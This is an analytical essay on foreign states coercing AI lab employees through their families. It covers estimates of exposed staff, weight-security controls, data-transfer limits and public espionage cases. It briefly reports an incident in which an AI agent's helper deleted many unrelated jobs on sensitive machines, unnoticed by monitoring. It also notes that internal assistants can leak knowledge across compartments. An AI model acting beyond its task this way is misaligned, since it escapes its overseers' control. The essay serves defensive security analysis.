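Mara's colleague Lin left Shanghai at 17 to study in Boston, and her parents still live in Shanghai. Another colleague, Jun, took his first degree in Beijing, moved to California for his doctorate and later brought his parents and sister to live nearby. The tracker would record Lin as American and Jun as Chinese, but Chinese officials could pressure Lin more easily. They could visit her parents at any time, whereas they would struggle to find anyone to threaten on Jun's account.

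Citizenship is no better a measure of who a foreign state could pressure. In January 2026 eleven US senators asked the Energy Secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). Like Mahmood, they cited the legal duty to help Chinese intelligence, and added that vetting cannot protect people from intimidation by their own government. Such a rule would stop applying to Lin the day she became an American citizen, but it would exclude Jun for as long as he remained a Chinese citizen.

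The Commerce Department used an even broader test in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic had to block all its foreign employees from both models, even a Canadian whose whole family lives in Toronto, until the department lifted the rule on 30 June.

Commentators also treat figures on researchers' origins as if they measured security risk. A Splice Today column, *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* (2026), cites Meta's seven China-born hires and the Chinese share of NeurIPS authors, and ends by calling for more American-born people in charge. The columnist says most Chinese-born engineers are not spies, but the figures cannot show how many are, or how many have relatives whom anyone could threaten. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what percentage of researchers engage in economic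 espionage.

American export rules come closer to measuring exposure. According to Just Security, the rules on military technology don't treat nationality alone as a reason to refuse access. They let some companies screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. The government's guidelines for security clearances also weigh foreign influence and financial vulnerability. A lab using similar criteria would notice Lin's parents, but it would also flag many people for ordinary contact with their families. Someone would still have to judge which contacts gave a state real leverage.

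Labs may not know how many of their own employees a foreign state could pressure. Many labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer must disclose the scope of any outside investigation of an employee and get the employee's written permission, and the employee can ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Labs could avoid the requirements by asking employees directly, but some employees would be too afraid of losing their jobs to answer honestly. The answers would also form a list of engineers and the cities where their parents live, which would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

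### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical lab has 2,000 technical staff, and 38 per cent of them are of Chinese origin, the tracker's figure for US institutions in 2022. That makes 760 people. If we assume that 70 per cent of them have close relatives in China, the Chinese state could reach the relatives of 532 employees.

The 70 per cent is a guess, since nobody has surveyed lab staff about their families. The GPT-5 list suggests that the 38 per cent may be much too high. The table shows how the result changes with both assumptions.

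| Chinese-origin share of staff | 30% have close relatives in China | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (300 people) | 90 | 150 | 210 | 270 |
| 25% (500 people) | 150 | 250 | 350 | 450 |
| 38% (760 people) | 228 | 380 | 532 | 684 |

The highest result is more than seven times the lowest. The assumption about relatives is the easier of the two to reason about. Most people in their thirties have at least one living parent, and most parents do not emigrate because their child has. The true figure might be closer to 90 per cent than 70 for researchers who arrived from China in the last few years, and closer to 30 per cent for those who arrived in 1998.

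Fewer researchers are exposed to coercion than have relatives within a state's reach. Officials would need to know that a researcher works at the lab and who her relatives are. She is also harder to coerce if she has lost touch with those relatives, or if they live on private savings rather than a state pension.

Other factors raise the number. The table leaves out people like Lin, whom the tracker records as American, and anyone with a Chinese spouse or with property in China but no family there. It also leaves out the leverage a state could in principle create over any of the 2,000, including people like Daniel.

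### Long residence and family moves

One argument for a lower count is that ties to another country weaken with time. Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 researchers have been affiliated with US institutions since at least 2019, and many have probably lived in the United States much longer, because most foreign researchers at US institutions came for graduate school. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has also fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to a Stanford report covered by Fortune (2026). If that continues, a growing share of the labs' Chinese-origin staff will have arrived long ago.

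Over those years, grandparents die, a brother takes a job in Vancouver and the family sells the flat. An engineer can also sponsor her parents for permanent residence, but only after becoming an American citizen, and she usually has to be a permanent resident for five years before applying for citizenship. Lin might be in her mid-thirties before she could bring her parents over, and they might prefer to stay among their friends in Shanghai.

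A state's leverage over a researcher can grow for many years after she moves abroad. When Mara was 28, her parents were in their fifties, healthy and employed, and an official could threaten little besides their careers. By the time she is 45, they will be in their seventies and will depend on a pension and a hospital. She will also probably be more senior at the lab and know more. The leverage disappears when her parents die or leave the country.

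Time in the country seems to protect employees most by making it safer to ask for help. Rahman reports that an employee on an H-1B visa who loses her job has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, and that the Trump administration has proposed abolishing this grace period. If Mara were on such a visa, she might fear that reporting the threat would cost her the job and send her back to the country whose officials had made it. A citizen doesn't face that danger, so a long-settled employee might be just as exposed as a recent arrival but much harder to coerce.

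Metz and Tan found that many Chinese researchers in the United States are wary of leaving because US visa rules might keep them from returning. If they never visit China as a result, Chinese officials can't impose an exit ban on them, but can still pressure them by visiting their parents.

Exposure to pressure may also depend on who chooses to stay abroad. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 per cent had returned to China in 2019 and 28 per cent by 2025. This is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings, because they followed one group over time, while The Economist compared different groups and so included younger authors. Some recent returnees told the magazine that they had moved back partly to be near their families. If people with the strongest family ties are the most likely to leave, those who remain should be somewhat less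 exposed than the Chinese-origin group as a whole. The effect is probably modest, because most still stay, and many people live far from parents they love.

In a lab with 2,000 technical staff, China could plausibly pressure between 100 and 500 people through their families. The middle of that range seems more likely than either end, but the evidence doesn't support a narrower estimate.

### How much the number matters

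An intelligence service needs only one person who knows the secret it is after, but few of the employees it could pressure may be able to reach the model weights. The table gives the chance that at least one exposed employee knows a particular secret, assuming that exposed employees are spread evenly through the invented lab.

| Exposed staff out of 2,000 | Secret known to 3 people | Known to 10 | Known to 30 |
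|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 500 | 58% | 94% | over 99% |

If 30 people know a training method, it matters little whether the lab has 100 exposed employees or 500, because an intelligence service would probably find someone to pressure either way. The number matters much more when only three people know the secret. Harris and Harris are therefore probably right about widely shared insights, even if they overestimate how many staff have ties to China. To argue that the state would find nobody to threaten, a sceptic would have to show either that exposure is very rare or that labs keep their secrets within tiny groups.

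The table also suggests that restricting access lowers the risk more than restricting hiring. If a lab with 100 exposed employees cuts the number of people who know a secret from 30 to three, the chance that at least one of them is exposed drops from 79 to 14 per cent. If it instead dismissed half of its exposed employees and left 30 people with the secret, the chance would fall only to 53 per cent. Fifty blameless people would also lose their jobs. These figures treat the people who know a secret as a random sample of employees, which real teams are not. If a lab's most senior researchers resemble Meta's first 11 hires, the people who know its best secrets may be more exposed than the average employee.

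The row for 20 people is for smaller countries. A lab might have 20 engineers with parents in Iran, or in Russia, without their appearing as a notable group in any talent survey. If Iran were willing to threaten people for secrets, it would have about a one in four chance of finding someone who knew a widely shared one, but it could hardly count on finding someone who knew a closely guarded one. India supplies far more researchers, but the size of a community is no guide to whether its government would threaten anyone. Each year it also becomes a weaker guide to who will come to work in America. In 2019 nearly all top-tier researchers with Indian first degrees went abroad, but by 2022 a fifth were staying to work in India, according to Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024).

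The OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recorder is a Saudi national. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. If his first degree was from MIT, the tracker would count him as American. The charge is unproven and doesn't show that anyone threatened him, so his case doesn't belong in a count of exposed employees. But a lab that looked only for recent arrivals from China would have had no reason to ask whether he needed protection.

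Some forms of pressure also work on employees who have no relatives abroad. According to Constantin, a Russian has been charged with stalking staff at Palantir, an American company that makes software for the military. Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. A stranger waiting outside a house in San Francisco can frighten an engineer from Ohio as easily as one from Shanghai, though American police can at least arrest him.

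## What one coerced employee could hand over

Most employees a foreign state could pressure probably can't copy their lab's best model, but many could explain part of how the lab trained it. So one coerced employee's usefulness to the state depends on whether it wants the model's weights or knowledge of how to train it.

### Five levels of security

In its 2024 study, RAND described five levels of security for weights, one for each of the five kinds of attacker in its catalogue.

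| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the controls that affect staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups have access, and the lab logs it |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Caps on access, approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices near the machines, occasional integrity tests |
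| 5 | Top states' top priorities | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone |

Level 2 leaves insiders out, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. Level 3 covers them but groups them with criminals, on the assumption that an insider has good access and few resources. A coerced employee could have both, because if an intelligence service threatened Mara, she would have her own access and the service's money, planning and technical advice. To withstand this, a lab needs at least level 4, although level 3 controls would already make such an attack much harder. In 2024 RAND thought that no lab could yet reach level 5.

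### How many people can reach the weights

At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits what comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about capping the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts that number drastically, for example to "the low tens". Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. Such a cut would hinder researchers who study what happens inside a model, because the popular software for this work gives them full access to the weights. As a compromise, RAND suggests building better interfaces so that fewer people need the file itself.

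The invented lab from the talent estimates shows how much a cap on the number of people who can reach the weights would help against coercion. It has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 532 are exposed because they have close relatives in China. If exposed employees are spread evenly through the lab and 50 people (2.5 per cent of the staff) can reach the weights, about 13 of those 50 would be exposed. The table compares other caps on the same assumption, and adds a case in which only 100 of the 2,000 are exposed.

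| People with access | Exposed people among them, if 532 are exposed | Chance of at least one, if 532 are exposed | Chance of at least one, if 100 are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50 | 13 | over 99% | 93% |
| 20 | 5 | over 99% | 64% |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 40% |

A cap in the low tens would therefore often leave a state with someone to threaten. Having fewer people reduces the risk, but if exposure is common, cutting the number of people from 50 to 20 does little by itself.

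Another advantage of a small group is that a lab can look after 50 people much better than 2,000. It can tell all of them, whatever their origin, how a state might approach them and whom to call. It can also pay for lawyers and help relatives who want to emigrate. RAND similarly recommends that labs at level 5 actively protect executives and staff who handle sensitive material.

A realistic count would also include the engineers who maintain the code that guards the weights, so it would be somewhat higher than 13. These engineers may never need to open the weights file, but they could still help a thief. RAND treats changes to that code as seriously as access to the weights.

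### Why access may not be enough

Employees with authorised access to a model can't necessarily take a copy of it. At level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and at least two must approve any change to the sensitive code.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 per cent of threatened employees give in. If one person can copy the weights, an intelligence service that threatens her has a 40 per cent chance of getting her help. If the lab requires two people and the service threatens both, the chance that both give in is 16 per cent. Threatening two people also raises the risk of discovery. If each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting the threat, the chance that at least one does is 51 per cent. These figures hold only if the two people decide independently and the second would notice an improper request. Requiring approval gives little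 protection if colleagues approve each other's requests without checking them. At level 4, RAND adds a delay of at least a day before a change to the code takes effect, so that several people have time to see it and object.

Most staff and all customers need only an interface that returns the model's answers. For researchers who need to run their own code, RAND suggests a server that accepts anything they upload but lets out very little data. A few people may need to work without these limits, and they could do so in a room with no network connection or personal devices.

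An incident at Anthropic shows the difference between using a model and copying its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed off the access the same day. Nobody took any weights. A coerced employee might likewise be able to give a foreign service temporary access to an unreleased model, which could be valuable. The lab could end that access once it found out, but it could never recall a copy of the weights.

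### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. This is a realistic size. In 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time protecting a single terabyte-sized file holding Claude's weights.

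The transfer time is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a terabyte takes 8,000 seconds. RAND gives the slowest speed in the table as one example of a limit on what researchers can take out.

| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte of weights | One page of text (3,000 bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
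| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 27 seconds |

At the fastest speed, someone could steal the model within about an hour. At 10 megabits per second, the security team would have nine days to notice the theft. Under the strictest limit, the model would be obsolete long before the copy was complete. But none of the limits would stop someone from sending a page that explained a training method.

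These times are upper estimates, because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises labs to assume that a useful copy could be a tenth the size of the original or less. At a tenth of the size, nine days would fall to about 22 hours, and 285 years to about 29 years.

A limit also has to cover everyone's combined traffic. RAND suggests a total below 1 per cent of the weights per year, but also suggests that up to 50 accounts could each have a gigabyte a month. Together those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model. The monthly allowance would still stop one coerced employee, who would need 83 years to take out a full terabyte, or eight for a copy a tenth of the size, but it offers much less protection against a group.

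RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits too. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and seriously disruptive to legitimate work. Anthropic has sided at least partly with the first group. In May 2025 it announced in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had introduced preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights.

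Slow transfers help only if somebody is watching. RAND wants software to flag unusual traffic and security staff to check a sample of what people do with the weights. Colleagues can also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure leaves out anyone who was never caught, and people who notice something may not act on it. In Mara's case, colleagues might see that she was distracted and sleeping badly, and assume that her father was ill.

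### What Anthropic claims to withstand

Anthropic has stated fairly precisely which insiders its security should stop. In May 2025 it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, to its most capable model. These consisted of more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the model's weights, and were meant mainly to stop non-state attackers.

The policy behind these protections covered "basic insider risk" but not sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The wording appears in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical LessWrong post that questions whether the company met even this standard. Anthropic had widened the exclusion that same month. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording also excluded an ordinary engineer whom a foreign service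 had threatened.

The position was similar in August 2026, when Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and hourly identity checks for the most privileged accounts. Sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws were still out of scope. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not stop such attackers and said no other frontier developer could either.

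Some protections still apply to threats that Anthropic calls "out of scope". Two-person approval, for example, would hinder Mara whether she acted out of greed or fear. But Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would be enough, and a company that sells to banks and governments has good reason to make that claim if it can. Its admission is therefore good evidence about its own security, but weaker evidence about its competitors, whose systems it can't inspect. OpenAI said publicly in October 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against insider threats, but that statement is old and didn't specify which insiders the safeguards should stop.

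The public also can't judge how well Anthropic's ten controls work, because the company blacked out caveats on six of them. One incident in the August report suggests that Anthropic's monitoring has gaps. An employee set an AI agent to work on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of other jobs. Automated monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. The deletion was apparently an accident, unrelated to espionage. But a lab that can't see everything its staff do on sensitive machines could also miss someone acting under threat.

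The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a goal of logging all critical development work and using AI to look for security threats, including worrying behaviour by staff. It also recommends that the whole industry have security roughly at RAND's level 4 once AI can do most AI research or can replace rare weapons experts. In the first case, it also recommends controls that would bind even a company's chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these industry-wide measures on its own. If its rivals don't adopt them, Anthropic's security may remain unable to protect against a coerced employee.

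### The reported flaw at OpenAI

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws. The first could give people access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The second, in his assessment, would have let any employee take weights off OpenAI's servers undetected. He said that OpenAI's own testers had found the second flaw and recorded it in internal documents, but that the company left both unfixed for months. He didn't know whether it had ever fixed them.

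If he was right, the number of people with authorised access to the weights did not matter during those months. In the invented lab, the state would have had 532 people it could coerce instead of 13, and none of them would have needed a colleague's approval.

The account comes from one unnamed person, and Harris and Harris don't say when the flaws existed. They blacked out part of the description of the first flaw, which is sensible but prevents outside experts from assessing it. The source didn't claim that anyone had used either flaw. Several other researchers told the brothers that lab security had improved somewhat over the previous year, though not enough to withstand a state. The account is believable, since companies often leave known flaws unfixed for too long. It shows why a lab's written rules can be a poor guide to what its staff could take, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's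 security today.

### Testing the ten-minute claim

None of these controls does much to protect an insight that someone can explain aloud. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that ten minutes is enough to pass it on. If they are right, a coerced employee could do enormous damage in one short conversation.

It is easy to believe that an employee could hand over some insights in ten minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few sentences can be enough to describe a new way of tuning a model, while a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Nobody could recite that much code. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, so some of the most valuable insights may also be among the shortest.

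The tenfold gain is more doubtful. Harris and Harris support it with DeepSeek's efficiency gain, but that came from three techniques combined. If each contributed equally, each multiplied efficiency by about 2.2, since 2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2 is a little over 10. They also cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who makes the same claim, but he may have heard it from the same circle of colleagues.

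Algorithmic progress averages about threefold a year, so a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. A single idea could occasionally match two years of the whole field's progress, as the transformer may have done. Most of what Mara knows will be worth far less, though several smaller insights could add up to as much.

The recipient also needs to be able to use the idea. A conversation "between experts" takes ten minutes because the listener already has years of experience. An intelligence officer without that experience, taking notes at Mara's kitchen table, would miss a lot. People learn much of the skill of training a large model by doing it, and find it hard to put into words. An engineer may recognise from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to fail, without being able to give a rule for it.

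DeepSeek's spending shows how expensive it can be to develop and use ideas that are simple to state. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Someone who stole the techniques before publication could have skipped some of the experiments, but would still have needed data, engineers and many chips.

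The benefit of a tenfold efficiency gain depends on how many chips the recipient already has. A developer with 50,000 suitable chips could do work that would otherwise take 500,000, which could be enough to match the best-equipped labs. A government with 50 chips would have the equivalent of 500, far too few to train a frontier model. It couldn't do much alone with the insight, but it could try to sell or trade it to someone better equipped, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

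The claim is therefore most plausible when the recipient is a strong Chinese lab, whose engineers could fill in what Mara left out. Such a lab may already be testing the same idea among fifty others, so learning that this one works could save it months. If the threat against her family continues, the service can ask her more questions when an experiment fails. Ten minutes might be enough to start the transfer, but making good use of a difficult method would probably take many conversations.

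### Dividing up what people know

Far more employees could hand over valuable insights than could hand over weights. If a fifth of the invented lab's technical staff know a particular training method, about 106 of the 532 exposed employees know it, while only 13 can reach the weights. Most of the other exposed employees presumably know something else valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that one knowledgeable employee can be enough for a thief to steal an insight.

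Lab secrets also leak without coercion. Harris and Harris say that as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers, they were receiving updates on confidential training runs at leading labs. A state with a few well-connected contacts in San Francisco might have heard the same things, so coercion matters more for insights that a lab keeps secret.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would make stricter at each security level. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. At level 3, the lab draws up formal lists of who may know what, gives projects code names and uses software to enforce the boundaries. At level 4, it encrypts each compartment separately so that no single insider can collect all the insights. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments.

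If a lab splits knowledge of a training method across compartments, an intelligence service that wanted the whole method would have to threaten someone in each one, and any of those people might report the threat. A single employee could still hand over one part, which might be valuable by itself.

Compartments hinder researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. An engineer who can't find out why a colleague's model learns faster may waste weeks repeating the colleague's mistakes. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong measures would slow the work, but they disagreed about when a secret was valuable enough to justify the delay.

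Internal AI assistants can undermine the compartments, because labs give them access to large amounts of code and documentation so that they can help with programming and research. If Mara asks one why her training run keeps failing, its answer might draw on a method that belongs to another team. She may not realise that the lab meant to keep the method from her, but a service that threatens her can now demand it. Security staff at frontier companies have told RAND's researchers that they are increasingly concerned about this.

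A lab can reduce the problem by limiting an assistant's access to what its user may already see. This is harder if the lab has trained the assistant on its own secret research, because the knowledge is then in the model's weights, where file permissions don't apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want labs to control the use of sensitive insights as training data from level 2 upwards. A lab can also record what its staff ask, as Anthropic plans to do for critical development work. The records could show that Mara had learned about another team's method, but not whether she later explained it to someone outside the lab.

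## What the public cases show

The fourth dispute is over how to interpret the public cases. No prosecutor or reporter has shown, in any of the main cases at American AI and chip companies, that a state threatened a frontier lab employee to get secrets. Sceptics can take this as a sign that such threats are rare, while Harris and Harris can reply that frightened people keep quiet. To judge between them, we need to know what happened in these cases and how often a threat would leave any public trace.

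| Person | What they took or allegedly took | State | Apparent motive | How far proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | More than 2,000 pages about AI data centres and chips | China, though prosecutors failed to prove he meant to help its government | A senior job and his own company | Theft convictions stand, but he is appealing |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings from an executive conference room | Saudi Arabia suspected, but not charged | Unknown | He has pleaded not guilty |
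| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Nothing known | China, allegedly | A personal relationship | Unproven, and China denies it |
| Unnamed engineer, Google | Nothing | Unknown | None, since he reported the approach | A second person confirmed his account |

### Linwei Ding's business in China

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to The Bureau's *Former Google Staffer Accused of Funneling Supercomputing Secrets to Beijing*, which summarises a 2025 indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He allegedly copied the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files within a year. The files described the chips and software that let Google's data centres train large models.

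A Beijing start-up was trying to recruit him at about the same time. Prosecutors say it offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in Shanghai, and that November he presented it to investors in Beijing.

Ding's main link to the Chinese state is his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. He wrote in it that his company's product would help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. The application is at most evidence of recruitment rather than coercion.

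Prosecutors struggled to prove even that much. They first charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later added economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of each crime. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

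Ding's AI espionage conviction, which Toner told the Senate was the first of its kind, no longer stands. The State Department has nonetheless sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The ruling shows only that prosecutors couldn't prove what Ding intended or knew, so Chinese officials may still have had a part in the theft. But the case gives almost no support to the coercion theory, even though Harris and Harris link to the indictment beside their claims about Chinese targeting. Ding founded a company and looked for investors, which someone acting out of fear for his family would be unlikely to do.

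### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that executives use the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

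According to the criminal complaint, Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, entered the room without authorization on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in his unattended bag in another room. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

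Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

The suspicion of spying is based on his Saudi connections. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also say he planned to fly one-way to Riyadh on 12 October. The FBI arrested him three days before the flight, and his wife and infant son left without him on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of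 planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his entire bail.

Judge Alex Tse found the consulate's offer troubling and at first refused bail. On 24 November he granted bail of $1 million with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the engineer's release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

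In an October filing, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They did not suggest that anyone had threatened him, and they describe the royal's approach as a job offer. The plane tickets are harder to interpret. A government might buy them to help a citizen's family, to reward a source, or to bring his relatives within its reach, and no public evidence favors the last explanation over the other two. Inferring spying or coercion from Alfozan's nationality and contacts would be unfair to him.

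The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes charges against three men who allegedly gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. The case concerned user accounts rather than AI, but if the allegations are right, Saudi Arabia was willing to use insiders at an American company despite the possible damage to its relations with Washington.

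### The allegations about Nvidia

Nvidia designs the chips on which most frontier labs train their models, but it isn't a frontier lab. The allegations concern an affair between Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, and Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. On 5 November 2026, three House committee chairmen described Alice Huang as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

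China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Jensen Huang wrote to House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy. American intelligence agencies disagree about whether she was a formal operative or an ordinary citizen whom the Chinese state had co-opted, according to a CNN report cited in The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026).

Even if the allegations are true, nobody has shown that he gave her any secrets, and the two news reports don't mention threats against him. An affair can give a spy leverage, because the spy could threaten to tell a spouse or a board, but it becomes coercion only when someone makes that threat. If the state did co-opt Alice Huang, she may herself have had little choice, though there is no public evidence on this.

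Reports have also linked the scandal to shipments of Nvidia chips to China. If Beijing mainly wanted the chips, the case would provide little evidence about whether it would coerce a researcher into revealing a training method.

### What The New York Times found

Court cases leave out approaches that fail or that companies handle privately. A New York Times investigation published on 2 December 2026 covers some of these. Its reporters studied court files and conducted more than 20 interviews with security specialists, company employees and former law enforcement personnel. According to IANS, they concluded that foreign spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively, and named Russia and the Gulf states as well as China.

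One engineer in Google's AI division told the newspaper about a woman who approached him at a gym in New York. She claimed to be from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He became suspicious and reported her. Google's security team told him she was most likely a spy.

A member of that team estimated that suspected honey traps (seductions aimed at getting secrets) had almost doubled in a year. Greater vigilance may explain part of the increase, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave staff new advice about honey traps in 2026. The advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies also discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad.

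This advice would not have helped Mara, whose trouble began when an officer visited her parents. It suggests that the companies worry about seduction and deception, or at least that they know better how to respond to them than to coercion. IANS's account of the investigation doesn't mention threats against employees or their relatives.

This is some evidence for the sceptics, because the newspaper interviewed people likely to hear about threats. But the Google engineer had turned down a stranger and done what his employer wanted, so he had little to fear from telling his story. An employee who had handed over a training method to protect her father would be much less likely to speak to a reporter, even anonymously.

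### The nearest example of coercion

A case involving the US Navy comes closer to coercion. According to The Korea Daily, in 2021 an operative working for China's Ministry of State Security recruited a Chinese national living in Oregon. The recruit found a Navy employee to act as a source and photographed a naval base. After their arrest, the operative and the recruit both said they had not been free to refuse the ministry.

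Neither man worked at an AI lab, and both had an obvious reason to say they had been forced. The Korea Daily doesn't describe a specific threat. If the men were telling the truth, the case supports Harris and Harris's claim that the ministry can pressure people living in America. The state would also have used that pressure to make someone gather secrets, rather than to silence a critic.

The Justice Department's announcement of what appears to be the same case quotes FBI director Kash Patel on "dead drops", the hidden places where the spies allegedly left payments for their sources. His remarks alone make it sound like a case about money. The men's own account suggests that some of those who organised the payments acted out of fear, and both descriptions could be accurate.

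### The wider record of insider theft

It would help to know what percentage of convicted spies acted under threat, but even the broader literature on Chinese economic espionage only describes motives. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) divides insiders into those who take secrets to a new job, those who keep leaking while employed, and those who let other thieves in. It says that insiders encouraged to steal by China's talent programmes acted for "patriotism or profit". That fits Ding, but a study of talent programmes will naturally find people who responded to rewards. The AI cases can't supply a percentage either, because Ding's is the only proven theft among the four in the table. Even if coercion lay behind 30 per cent of all insider thefts, there would be a 70 per cent chance that a single known case did not involve it.

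### How much silence proves

If each attempt to coerce a lab employee has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of attempts. For five attempts this is 0.59, so having no public cases would be unsurprising. For fifty it is 0.005, so having none would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than fifty attempts. The table shows how much these results depend on the 10 per cent assumption.

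| Chance that each attempt becomes public | 5 attempts all stay hidden | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.0008 | Almost zero |

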